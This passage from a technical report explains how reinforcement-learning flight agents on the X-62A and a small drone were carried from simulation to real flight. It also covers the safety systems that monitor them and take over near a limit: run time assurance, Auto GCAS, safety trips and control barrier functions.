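where $\xi$ is the set of parameters for an episode, $p$ is the distribution they come from, and $J$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in that version of the aircraft. The hope is that the real aircraft falls somewhere within the range.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues increased the variation gradually, from zero to 30 percent above or below the fitted values. The agent moved to a harder stage whenever it caught 75 percent of its targets, but it never completed the hardest stages. The policy is therefore cautious, and they say that so much variation reduces performance. They took the 30 percent from earlier work and don't know whether they needed that much.

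After the flights, the researchers discovered that their simulator had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy still flew the real drone, which is evidence of robustness, as they say, but the mistake was also in the safer direction. An agent that expects to turn badly starts its turns early. If the simulated aircraft had turned twice as well as the real one, the agent would have learned to start turning too late, which can cause a fighter to break a separation rule.

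Randomisation also has a weakness when the goal is to avoid all violations, because training maximises average reward. Suppose the simulator varies lift, lag and weight independently. Only one episode in a thousand will have an aircraft in the worst tenth for all three, so the agent loses very little average reward by flying it badly. But the real aircraft has one set of values, and if all three are in the worst tenth, the agent risks a violation on every flight.

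### Leaving the control surfaces to another controller

Another way to shrink the gap is to give the agent less to do. It can command a load factor and a roll rate and leave a conventional controller, called the inner loop, to move the surfaces. The inner loop measures what the aircraft is actually doing and corrects it. Let $r$ be the real aircraft's response to its controls divided by the simulated aircraft's. If the agent sets the elevator directly, it gets $r$ times the load factor it expects. If an inner loop multiplies any shortfall by $K$ and adds it to the command, the result is

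$$\frac{N}{N_{\text{cmd}}} = \frac{r(1+K)}{1 + rK}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a command of 6 g, direct control produces 4.8 g. An inner loop with $K = 9$ produces 5.85.

The ACE agents had this kind of help from the flight control computer, as did Singletary and colleagues' safety program. The drone team instead let their network move the control surfaces directly, so they also had to simulate the aircraft's low-level behaviour, and any error in that simulation could affect the policy.

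*BVR Sim*, the open simulator for long-range air combat, measures how much the inner loop matters. Its agents choose a heading, altitude and speed, and a separate controller flies the aircraft. The developers tested a policy trained only on the F-16 in five aircraft, with 960 fights in each, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. They then repeated the test with the F-16's controller settings in every aircraft.

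| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

On the four aircraft new to it, the policy won 45.5 percent of its fights with the right inner-loop settings and 13.2 percent with the wrong ones. The two F-16 results come from the same settings, so the small difference between them is due to chance. A policy trained on all five aircraft did better overall with the right settings, but the broader training did not make up for an unsuitable inner loop. With the F-16's settings, that policy still won less than 1 percent of its fights in the F/A-18 and F-22.

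The comparison was entirely in simulation, from one simulated aircraft to another, and only summary results survive from the original runs. It measured wins, so the F-22's 80 percent win rate does not show how often that aircraft broke a rule.

An inner loop can push the aircraft past a safety limit even when the agent's command is within it. For comparison with their network, van Hamersveld and colleagues built a conventional autopilot and tuned it by hand. In simulation, its acceleration loop overshot its target by 15 to 26 percent and took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to settle. With the same overshoot, a fighter given a 6 g command, which is within the X-62A's limit, would peak at 6.9 to 7.6 g, which is above it.

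The X-62A can also correct a mismatch between model and aircraft by using its simulation system to make the aircraft fly like the model, which few other aircraft can do. Before the first agents flew, the team checked how well the jet could imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet 25 and an F-16, according to Breaking Defense. The F-16 was the most useful check because the team could compare the imitation with a real F-16.

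### Margins inside each limit

The safety margin has to cover whatever error remains. In the diving example, weak lift adds about 150 feet to the altitude lost, and a tenth of a second's delay adds another 62. If the altitude reading can be wrong by 50 feet, the total is about 265 feet. The engineer then trains the agent with a floor of 5,265 feet and checks the flight log against 5,000. The agent will still dive as low as its constraint allows, but that now leaves 265 feet for error. The engineer could justify a smaller margin if the errors were independent and random, since they would rarely all be bad at once, but weak lift affects every dive.

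The drone's developers built a margin into its reward to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift because the angle of attack is too high. They set the limit at 25 degrees and at first only ended the episode when the agent reached it. Many episodes ended this way, but the agent did not learn to avoid a stall. The developers then added a penalty that started at a warning angle well below the limit and grew quickly, reaching almost half its full value a fifth of the way from the warning angle to the limit. In the simulated flight they examined most closely, the angle of attack stayed within 10 degrees.

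The 500-foot difference between Shield AI's minimum separation and the Air Force's basic rule can also serve as a margin. At a closing speed of 1,760 feet per second, it allows for a little over a quarter of a second of delay.

### How the drone flew

The interceptor weighed 2.87 kilograms and had a wingspan of 1.7 metres. Its network sent commands straight to the control surfaces and the motor. To separate the problem of flying from the problem of seeing, the team began with virtual targets that a program drew onto the camera's view.

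The drone flew through a stationary virtual target on five of six attempts. Against a moving one, it came within the required 3 metres on four of eight attempts and narrowly missed on two. On the other two, it steered away from the target and the team stopped the run. The likely cause was the filter that estimated the target's position from camera data. When its estimates went far beyond the range that occurred in simulation, the policy began to diverge.

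The team counted three interceptions in six attempts against a real drone whose pilot tried to evade. Both pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision, and the closest distances, estimated from video, were roughly 3 to 8 metres, so the success criterion was looser than in the earlier tests. The sample is small, and the results describe the best of more than 120 policies the team had trained, the one that worked in the air.

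The policy transferred well from simulation to flight, including a behavior its developers couldn't explain. The drone constantly wagged its rudder in both. The swings grew with the agent's estimate of the distance to its target, even when the researchers fed it a false distance. They tested several explanations, including that the motion helped the agent estimate range or find a lost target, but rejected or failed to confirm all of them.

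### The first flights and fly-fix-fly

Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense reports that the first two flights were delayed from 1 to 9 December, and that by the 16th the ACE agents had flown about eight times and AFRL's own agents about six. AFRL's dates probably cover the whole test period, which would explain the earlier start, but the flight counts still differ slightly.

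ACE had planned to test on smaller aircraft first. According to DARPA, the X-62A let the programme go straight from simulation to a full-size fighter, which saved at least a year. The agents fought only computer-generated opponents, with simulated weapons, from various starting positions. AFRL's agents fought beyond visual range, while the ACE agents dogfought.

AFRL reports that both groups stayed within the real boundaries of the airspace. Breaking the minimum separation carried no risk of collision, because the other aircraft were simulated. The flights could test whether the X-62A responded as the simulator predicted, but not how the agents would handle a human opponent or errors in another jet's reported position.

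Little technical detail has been published. Hefron reported no "major issues" but mentioned differences from simulation, which DARPA didn't specify. They could have been harmless differences in turn rate, or delays that brought an agent close to a limit. Shield AI later called the mismatch between simulation and real flight one of the most significant lessons of its live tests, but it didn't give measurements either.

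The teams dealt with such differences using a method called fly-fix-fly. After a flight, engineers recreate it in simulation from the recorded data, which can help them locate the error. If they feed the recorded commands into the simulator and the simulated jet takes a different path, the flight model is wrong. If they give the agent the recorded observations and it issues different commands, the problem is more likely in the software or its timing. They then correct the simulator, adjust the agent, or both.

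The new version goes back into the aircraft, which on the ground "acts as its own ground simulator", Chris Cotting of the Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense. Engineers can therefore test the agent on the aircraft's own computers before takeoff. Johns Hopkins APL says it wrote a program that connects every team's agents to the jet. On the first day, two entirely different agents flew less than two hours apart. AFRL says its team updated agents from flight data and flew them again within hours, without any airworthiness or safety problems, and it credits the safety trips for this speed.

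Whether a team can fix a problem in a few hours depends on what it has to change. Adjusting a reward and continuing training from the existing weights is fairly quick. If the engineers change what the agent observes, they usually have to start again from random weights. Training from scratch took hours even for the small drone, and up to a month for the policies Lockheed Martin entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

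Fly-fix-fly is a good way to improve an agent, but each fix produces a new policy, so ten clean flights by ten versions are weaker evidence about the last version than ten clean flights of its own would be. The drone team instead stopped changing a policy once it worked in the air. They kept it even after finding the mistake in their simulator, so that they could compare its flights with one another. Fly-fix-fly also finds only the faults that appear in flight. A pilot who notices an overly aggressive approach can report it that afternoon, but a fault that occurs once in a thousand fights will probably not appear in time for anyone to fix it.

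### Have Remy

In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, Skunk Works, ran a project called Have Remy to address the gap between simulator and aircraft. It was named after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who steers a cook by pulling his hair. The agents had to dodge surface-to-air missiles, which is a narrower task than a dogfight but involves flying near the limits of the aircraft.

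Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot, and 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer, both from the school, described the project to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomised conditions. "The agents must learn to adapt," Wang said. The best moved on to more detailed simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which was about six flights over Edwards that autumn.

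The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on the tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then responded to a simulated missile. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety parameters. The crew then took back control.

Most of the maneuvers were familiar to the pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Once, however, an agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed the nose away, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats before the jet dived. Wang called one of the flights "extremely nauseating". The agent may have done the same thing in simulation, with nobody aboard, so this wasn't necessarily a failure of transfer. It also didn't necessarily violate the safety rules, since the X-62A's limits allow some negative g and the F-16 restriction on pushing applies to dodging gunfire.

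Lockheed Martin makes the larger claims. *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions, agents that learned in hours, more than 100 test points in the air, and "robust sim-to-real transfer". A test point is one planned trial within a flight, so six flights would have averaged about 17 each. The company also reports that its engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in flight, then debug and update it within hours. The Aviationist points out that the announcement does not make clear whether the team repeated this cycle many times or went through the stages once.

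Wu, Wang and Matthew Beard, a manager at Lockheed Martin, agreed that the agents had successfully transferred from simulation to real flight. They stressed that the aim was never to evade every missile, because some scenarios made that impossible. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a successful evasion and credits the agent with detecting the missile. The missile was simulated, so the test covered the agent's flying but not its ability to detect a missile with real sensors.

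Neither the company nor the participants reported a measured difference between simulated and real flight paths, or how many runs ended because an agent exceeded the safety parameters. The number of runs ended this way would be the most useful figure for judging whether the agents kept to their limits.

The project also included monitors that compared an agent's real behaviour with its simulated behaviour, and the students gave feedback on them. Lockheed Martin hasn't published the algorithms. A simple version would run a simulator on board, start it from the jet's current state, and compare its prediction with what happens:

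$$d(t) = \lVert x_{\text{real}}(t+1) - x_{\text{sim}}(t+1) \rVert$$

If the simulator predicts a height of 5,900 feet one second from now and the jet turns out to be at 5,700, the monitor raises an alarm. This would help because pre-flight results become less reliable once the aircraft leaves the conditions they covered. But the monitor only checks whether the flight matches the simulator's predictions, and a jet can match them perfectly while descending below the altitude floor. Lockheed Martin concludes that such agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time". The flights give some support for monitoring and control, but the drone's unexplained rudder behavior is a reason to doubt that a successful transfer shows understanding.

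### Good average transfer and rare violations

When an agent moves from simulation to a real aircraft, its average performance can stay almost the same while it breaks the safety rules far more often. Suppose that in simulation its closest approach to the opponent averages 1,400 feet, with a standard deviation of 100 feet, and follows a bell curve. The 1,000-foot limit is then four standard deviations below the average, and the agent breaks it about once in 32,000 fights. In the real jet, delays and gusts reduce the average to 1,370 feet and raise the standard deviation to 130. The average has fallen by only 2 percent, but the agent now breaks the limit about once in 450 fights, roughly 70 times as often.

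Test flights would probably not reveal this, since the agent has an 80 percent chance of getting through 100 real fights without a violation. The test team would see slightly wider variation but no violations.

The bell curve may even be too optimistic, because it treats a bad fight as an ordinary fight with larger errors. The drone passed within 0.3 metres of the moving virtual target on its best run, but it aborted two others, turning away altogether when its position estimates went beyond its training data. Measuring the successful runs more precisely would not have predicted those failures. The important things to know about a fighter are how often it will meet conditions outside its training and what it will do then.

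## Systems that take control when a limit is near

An agent may meet conditions that its simulator never included, and nobody can be sure what it will command then. Run time assurance is meant to keep the aircraft safe in those conditions by using a simpler system that monitors the agent and takes over when a limit is near. Engineers built such systems to protect human pilots before they applied them to neural networks, and the one on the F-16 has recovered aircraft from dives after their pilots lost consciousness.

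### Why the agent itself needs no proof

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. The primary controller, which flies the aircraft most of the time, can be a human, a neural network or any other program too complicated to verify. A monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a constraint. A backup controller has a safe manoeuvre ready, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft.

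Like the pendulum filter described earlier, the monitor can simulate the agent's latest command for one time step, followed by the backup manoeuvre. The switch lets the command through only if the simulated jet meets every constraint and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle above the floor.

Let $S$ be the set of states from which the backup manoeuvre succeeds, and let $F(x,u)$ be the state that follows $x$ under command $u$. The rule is then

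$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{agent}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To prove safety, suppose the jet starts in $S$. If the switch accepts the agent's command, the next state is in $S$, because the monitor has just checked it. If the switch rejects the command, the jet begins a backup manoeuvre that works from its current state, so it stays in $S$. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the jet never leaves $S$.

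The constraint holds however the agent chooses its commands, even if the agent is badly trained or completely random. But the argument fails if the monitor misses a danger, the backup manoeuvre doesn't work or the switch sticks, so engineers have to prove those three parts correct. Some engineers relax this requirement for the backup controller. They let an unproven program propose escape routes, provided the monitor checks each route before relying on it. If the program fails to find a new route that passes, the jet follows the last one that did.

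The proof applies to a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. Predictions also become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run. Engineers can simulate a range of possible paths instead of one and require all of them to be safe, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier.

The sensors must also be accurate. If the altitude reading is 300 metres too high, even a monitor that works perfectly can allow a dive into the ground. Designers therefore add checks for missing signals and implausible values.

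The jet must also be in $S$ when the crew turns the system on. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed Have Leash, the proposed formation test with a learned agent, and found that a crew could engage the agent so close to the airspace boundary, or to the other aircraft, that no controller could prevent a violation. They added a requirement to check the starting position before engaging the agent.

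### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. To prevent them, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. In this system, the human pilot is the untrusted primary controller.

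Auto GCAS combines the jet's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. It keeps predicting the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the jet will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. That made it possible to verify the manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trusted it more because it matched their own training.

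In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognised the danger early and radioed him three times to recover, but had no way to move the jet's controls. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

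### When the recovery has to start

Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second with its wings level. During the pull-up it flies roughly along an arc of a circle. One of the 5 g only cancels gravity and the other four bend the path, so the radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g(n-1)} = \frac{250^2}{9.81 \times 4} \approx 1590 \text{ metres}$$

and the height lost before the jet is level is

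$$\Delta z = R\,(1 - \cos 45^\circ) \approx 470 \text{ metres}$$

A recovery that starts 400 metres above the ground is therefore too late, even if the system reacts instantly. The logarithmic formula used earlier for the 6.8 g pull-out gives 450 metres. The simple formula slightly overestimates the height needed because gravity directly opposes the pull only when the jet is level.

Reaction time adds to the height lost. The jet descends 177 metres every second, so if it needs one second to roll upright and build up to 5 g, it loses about 640 metres in total. The height lost in the arc alone grows with the square of the speed, and at 300 metres per second it is 670 metres.

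Auto GCAS is designed to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, but the same calculation applies to a training floor. With the same one-second delay, a monitor using this manoeuvre to keep the jet above 5,000 feet would have to trigger at about 7,100 feet.

Triggering too early is also a problem, because the system then takes control from a pilot who is flying safely. For a study in 1995, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to define a nuisance activation as one where the system could have waited at least 1.5 seconds longer before the recovery would just scrape the ground. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the dive above, the jet loses about 265 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between 640 and 910 metres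 above the ground.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The highest published count of saves is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, in *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its page.

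Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. AGCAS engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving their lives.

A count of saves doesn't include the times when the system should have acted and didn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of deaths from this kind of crash. That claim is about what the system could do, and it can't be derived from the saves alone.

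Neither organisation gives a count of nuisance activations alongside its count of saves, though it would be just as useful. During development, one pilot suggested that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's requirements reflect this worry. The developers put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third.

Because of that order, Auto GCAS is designed not to activate in several situations, even if a crash is coming. These include landing, aerial refuelling, flight at very high angles of attack or very low speed, and failure of a subsystem it relies on. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system also can't react to an obstacle missing from its terrain map. A slow, hard-turning dogfight could bring a jet close to some of these conditions,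 so even a proven system wouldn't cover everything an agent might do.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A's safety trips also have a monitor and a switch, but they hand the jet to the safety pilot and don't return control to the agent. The Air Current reports that the trips cover more than 200 limits.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list examples of what the trips may monitor: control surface angles and speeds, angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed and roll rate. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own, so the safety pilot has some room to recover if the agent exceeds one.

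All these quantities describe the jet itself. The list doesn't include altitude, distance to the airspace boundary or distance to another aircraft. The list is incomplete, since there are over 200 limits, but Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a separate system for collisions and boundaries, which suggests that the trips don't cover them. If so, the trips mainly stop an agent from overstressing the jet or losing control of it. The agent and the pilots would then have to follow a minimum-separation rule themselves, and an agent could fly straight at an opponent without causing a trip.

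The trips also explain how teams could fly updated agents within hours. Engineers sometimes switched agents in minutes, according to AFRL. An airworthiness review establishes whether an aircraft is safe to fly. If that depends on the trips, the original flight controls and the safety pilot, the review doesn't need to be repeated for a new agent. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about run time assurance in general. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

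That reasoning applies only to dangers the protections can handle. A new agent's behaviour near other aircraft mattered much more once real F-16s replaced the simulated opponents used in the first flights. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Problems with switching

If an agent's command would take the jet slightly over a limit, the backup controller replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would have been enough. Gray, who has been on board when safety trips occurred, said "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". Singletary and colleagues criticise such takeovers as disruptive and propose blending the agent's commands with the backup controller's instead.

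Returning control to the agent as soon as the danger passes can also cause problems, because the agent may immediately repeat the dangerous command and control can switch back and forth many times. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the jet is clear of the terrain. The X-62A leaves the agent disconnected, which is safer but ends the fight.

False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. If one dive in 10,000 would end in a crash, a monitor that catches every such dive but also triggers wrongly in one dive in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for each real save, even though it is right 99.9 percent of the time. On the X-62A, each false alarm would end an engagement. Agents that fight well tend to fly near the limits, so a cautious monitor would interrupt them most often.

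The right balance between late takeovers and false alarms depends on the rule. Acting slightly late is more dangerous at the minimum separation than at a 5,000-foot training floor, so it would make sense to accept more false alarms for the separation rule.

A backup manoeuvre can also be dangerous near another aircraft. Suppose a jet is flying level at 250 metres per second towards rising ground, with its opponent 1,200 feet directly above on the same course. The ground system doesn't account for the opponent, so it pulls up at 5 g as designed. The jet climbs about 570 feet in three seconds, which leaves the two aircraft about 630 feet apart, inside Shield AI's 1,000-foot limit and still converging.

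The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) is the equivalent for midair collisions. It evaluates nine manoeuvres, because the best escape depends on where the other aircraft is going. The X-62A carried it for Have Raider, an earlier formation test without a learned agent, but the system only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision.

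When an opponent descends toward a jet that is already low, the system that prevents midair collisions may command a dive and the one that prevents ground collisions a climb. One of two solutions developers have tried, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), considers both dangers together and rejects any midair escape manoeuvre that would fly the jet into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say this produces better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time.

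The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the systems separate and deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify each part separately and add new ones easily. But the jet may break a less important rule to avoid a more critical danger, for instance by leaving its airspace to avoid the ground. The proof for the whole aircraft also depends on the part that ranks the dangers.

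The X-62A's trips could also conflict with collision avoidance. If an agent pulled hard to avoid a collision and approached the load factor limit, a trip would disconnect it in the middle of the turn and stabilise the jet. This would protect the airframe from excessive g but make the collision more likely. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require the collision avoidance system in Have Leash to work inside the limits of the trips. That prevents the conflict, but the system can't use the hardest turns the airframe could survive.

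### What a safety pilot can do in time

When an automatic protection fails or doesn't apply, the safety pilot has to deal with the problem. In the Have Leash design, a fault in the collision avoidance system automatically gives control of the jet to the safety pilot.

A pilot on board can respond to problems that nobody programmed a monitor to detect, such as a stray aircraft or an agent that is behaving oddly within its limits. He can also look out of the window when the data link fails. But he has to be fit to take over. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list distraction, excessive workload, disorientation and loss of consciousness as hazards, and the agent's own turns could cause the last two. If a monitor trips and control passes to an unconscious pilot, nobody is flying the jet, though it may be stable.

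Time is the harder limit in a nose-to-nose pass. In the earlier example of two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour, a pilot 2,000 feet from the other jet had about half a second left, and a 6 g turn had to begin when the jets were about 5,600 feet apart to keep 1,000 feet of separation. If the safety pilot needs one second to notice the problem and take control, he has to start reacting at about 7,400 feet.

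If the pilot of the other F-16 turns away at the same moment, 4,000 feet is enough, or about 5,800 feet with the same delay. But in a nose-to-nose start the agent is supposed to fly towards its opponent, so four seconds before the pass, an agent that is about to turn away safely may look exactly like one that isn't.

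## Control barrier functions and their test on an F-16

A switching system does not intervene until the last safe moment, when it replaces the agent's whole command. Control barrier functions allow a filter that restricts the agent a little at first and more as the aircraft gets closer to a limit. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew such a filter on the X-62A while a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and its airspace, but it slightly exceeded its load factor limit in some tests.

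### Invariant sets and the barrier condition

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if an aircraft that starts inside the set stays inside it forever. For example, if a controller holds a level jet at its current height, the set of level-flight states above 5,000 feet is forward invariant under that controller. The set of all states above 5,000 feet isn't forward invariant under any controller, because it includes a jet in a vertical dive at 5,100 feet. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set, called a control invariant set, that some controller can keep the jet inside using only commands the jet can carry out.

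The barrier condition limits how fast the safety function $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ is zero. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second, a jet 500 feet above it at up to 50, and a jet at the floor not at all. The small simulated aircraft that learned without a violation used this kind of filter.

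The standard filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested:

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the agent's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

A fighter complicates this because the stick doesn't set the rate of descent. It sets the load factor, which then changes the rate of descent over the next second or so. The height above the floor therefore doesn't respond to the command at once, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a common fix, which is to apply the condition to an extended function that includes the rate:

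$$h_e = h + \frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{dh}{dt}$$

Suppose a jet is 1,000 feet above the floor in a shallow dive, descending at 80 feet per second. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, $h_e$ is $1{,}000 - 80/0.1 = 200$. The barrier condition on $h_e$ then requires an upward acceleration of at least 6 feet per second squared, which takes about 1.2 g with the wings level. The filter would therefore raise a request for 0.8 g to 1.2 g but leave a request for 2 g unchanged.

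### Why limited controls make a safe set hard to find

The filter only works if the jet can carry out at least one command that meets the condition. The jet in the earlier example, diving at 45 degrees and 600 mph, loses just under 1,200 feet if it pulls out at 6.8 g, the X-62A's limit. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the extended function forbids this dive within 6,200 feet of the floor, which would rule out a lot of ordinary flying. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the distance drops to about 1,240 feet, but at that height the condition requires roughly 14 g, so the jet can't carry out any command that meets it.

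The best value of $\gamma$ for this dive is about 0.22, which starts the recovery 2,800 feet above the floor. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, that value would require 11 g. An engineer could keep adjusting $\gamma$ until every test case worked, but an untested case might still fail.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, make this objection to tuned filters in general. They also give a simple case in which the right function is known. A vehicle at position $s$ moves at speed $v$ towards a barrier at $C$ and can brake at no more than $a$. The distance $C - s$ ignores speed, like the plain separation and altitude functions, so they subtract the stopping distance:

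$$h = C - s - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. When it is 50 metres from a wall, the distance is still positive, but this function gives 50 − 75 = −25. The negative value is correct because a crash is already certain.

There is no such simple formula for an aircraft that rolls, pitches and turns under several limits at once. A general method solves an equation over the whole range of possible states, but Chen and colleagues say that it typically can't be used with more than four state variables. The Guardrails model described below has eight, so a grid with 100 values for each would have $10^{16}$ points.

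### Simulating the escape

The backup-set method simulates a backup manoeuvre during the flight, like the monitor in the Simplex architecture, instead of working out the whole safe set in advance. The present state counts as safe if the simulated path over the next $T$ seconds meets every constraint and ends in a small set of states where the manoeuvre keeps the jet safe indefinitely.

The Simplex monitor only needs a yes or no, but the backup-set method also keeps the smallest margin along the path. If $\varphi_b(\tau, x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and $h_b$ is non-negative inside the small set, then

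$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h(\varphi_b(\tau, x)),\ h_b(\varphi_b(T, x))\right\}$$

When a jet in the 45-degree dive is 1,500 feet above the floor, its present margin is 1,500 feet. If the backup manoeuvre is an immediate 6.8 g pull-out, the jet's lowest point is about 300 feet above the floor, so $h_I$ is at most 300.

The states with $h_I \ge 0$ form a control invariant set, because a jet that follows the backup manoeuvre stays on a path the computer has already checked. Chen and colleagues prove that a filter built on this set always has a valid command, because the backup command is always valid. A longer simulation can only enlarge the set, since it gives the jet more time to reach safety.

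However, the set is usually smaller than it could be because it depends on the chosen manoeuvre. A 5 g pull-out would need about 1,700 feet, so the filter would treat a jet at 1,500 feet as unsafe even though a harder pull would save it. Chen and colleagues find that in many practical problems a good backup manoeuvre gives a set close to the largest possible.

In practice, the computer also checks only certain points on the path. If these points are a tenth of a second apart, the diving jet can drop up to 62 feet between them. The engineer can calculate the largest possible error and add a margin for it.

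### A neural network supervised in simulation

In a 2024 study, Molnar and colleagues used the extended function and a variation on it, without backup sets. They first tested these on a simplified aircraft with seven state variables: three for position, three for attitude, and speed. The filter could change the aircraft's acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate.

With the extended function, the aircraft avoided a collision by speeding up and climbing, without rolling. The function included the aircraft's velocity but not its bank angle, and rolling affects velocity only indirectly, by tilting the lift, so the filter left the roll command unchanged. This became a problem when the aircraft approached a geofence, a boundary it may not cross. The filter slowed the aircraft to a standstill in front of the fence, which satisfied the constraint but is impossible for an F-16.

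Their solution was to calculate a safe turn rate $R_s$ and subtract a penalty when the actual turn rate $R$ differed from it:

$$h = h_e - \frac{(R_s - R)^2}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. The turn rate depends on bank angle, so the filter now had a reason to roll. The simulated aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right and flew along a geofence with two sides. The other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed, and the required separation was only 30 metres, about a fifth of the Air Force's 500-foot minimum.

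They then tried the filter on a much more detailed X-62A model built from flight test data. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, flew the simulated jet. When the jet headed towards another aircraft, the filter altered the network's throttle, roll and load factor commands, and the jet evaded it.

This is encouraging because the filter relied only on the simplified aircraft model and still worked on the detailed one. But the test used a single type of encounter, and on the detailed model it covered only collision avoidance. Geofencing was tested only on the simplified model. The network's task was also much easier than that of a dogfighting agent, which might try to get closer to the other aircraft.

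The filter had no formal limits on its commands. Molnar and colleagues explain that capping the commands would invalidate the proof of safety. The detailed simulation stopped whenever the jet exceeded a limit on quantities such as load factor or angle of attack, so they tuned the filter to keep the jet within those limits. They write that the filter "successfully guarantees safety" in this simulation. That claim is too strong, because the guarantee applies to the simplified aircraft model. They call the test a first step, however, and propose using backup sets to handle limited controls.

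### How Guardrails works

Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues flew, is based on backup sets. Andrew Singletary has a commercial interest in the idea because he co-founded and runs 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots.

The aircraft model has eight state variables. They are the roll, pitch and yaw angles $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$, the north and east positions $p_N$ and $p_E$, the altitude $H$, the roll rate $P$ and the load factor $N_z$. The filter commands a roll rate $u_P$ and a load factor $u_z$, and the state changes according to

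$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\phi &= P + \frac{N_z g}{V}\sin\phi\tan\theta, & \dot\theta &= \frac{g}{V}(N_z\cos\phi - \cos\theta), & \dot\psi &= \frac{N_z g\sin\phi}{V\cos\theta},\\
\dot p_N &= V\cos\theta\cos\psi, & \dot p_E &= V\cos\theta\sin\psi, & \dot H &= V\sin\theta,\\
\dot P &= \frac{u_P - P}{\tau_P}, & \dot N_z &= \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z}
\end{aligned}$$

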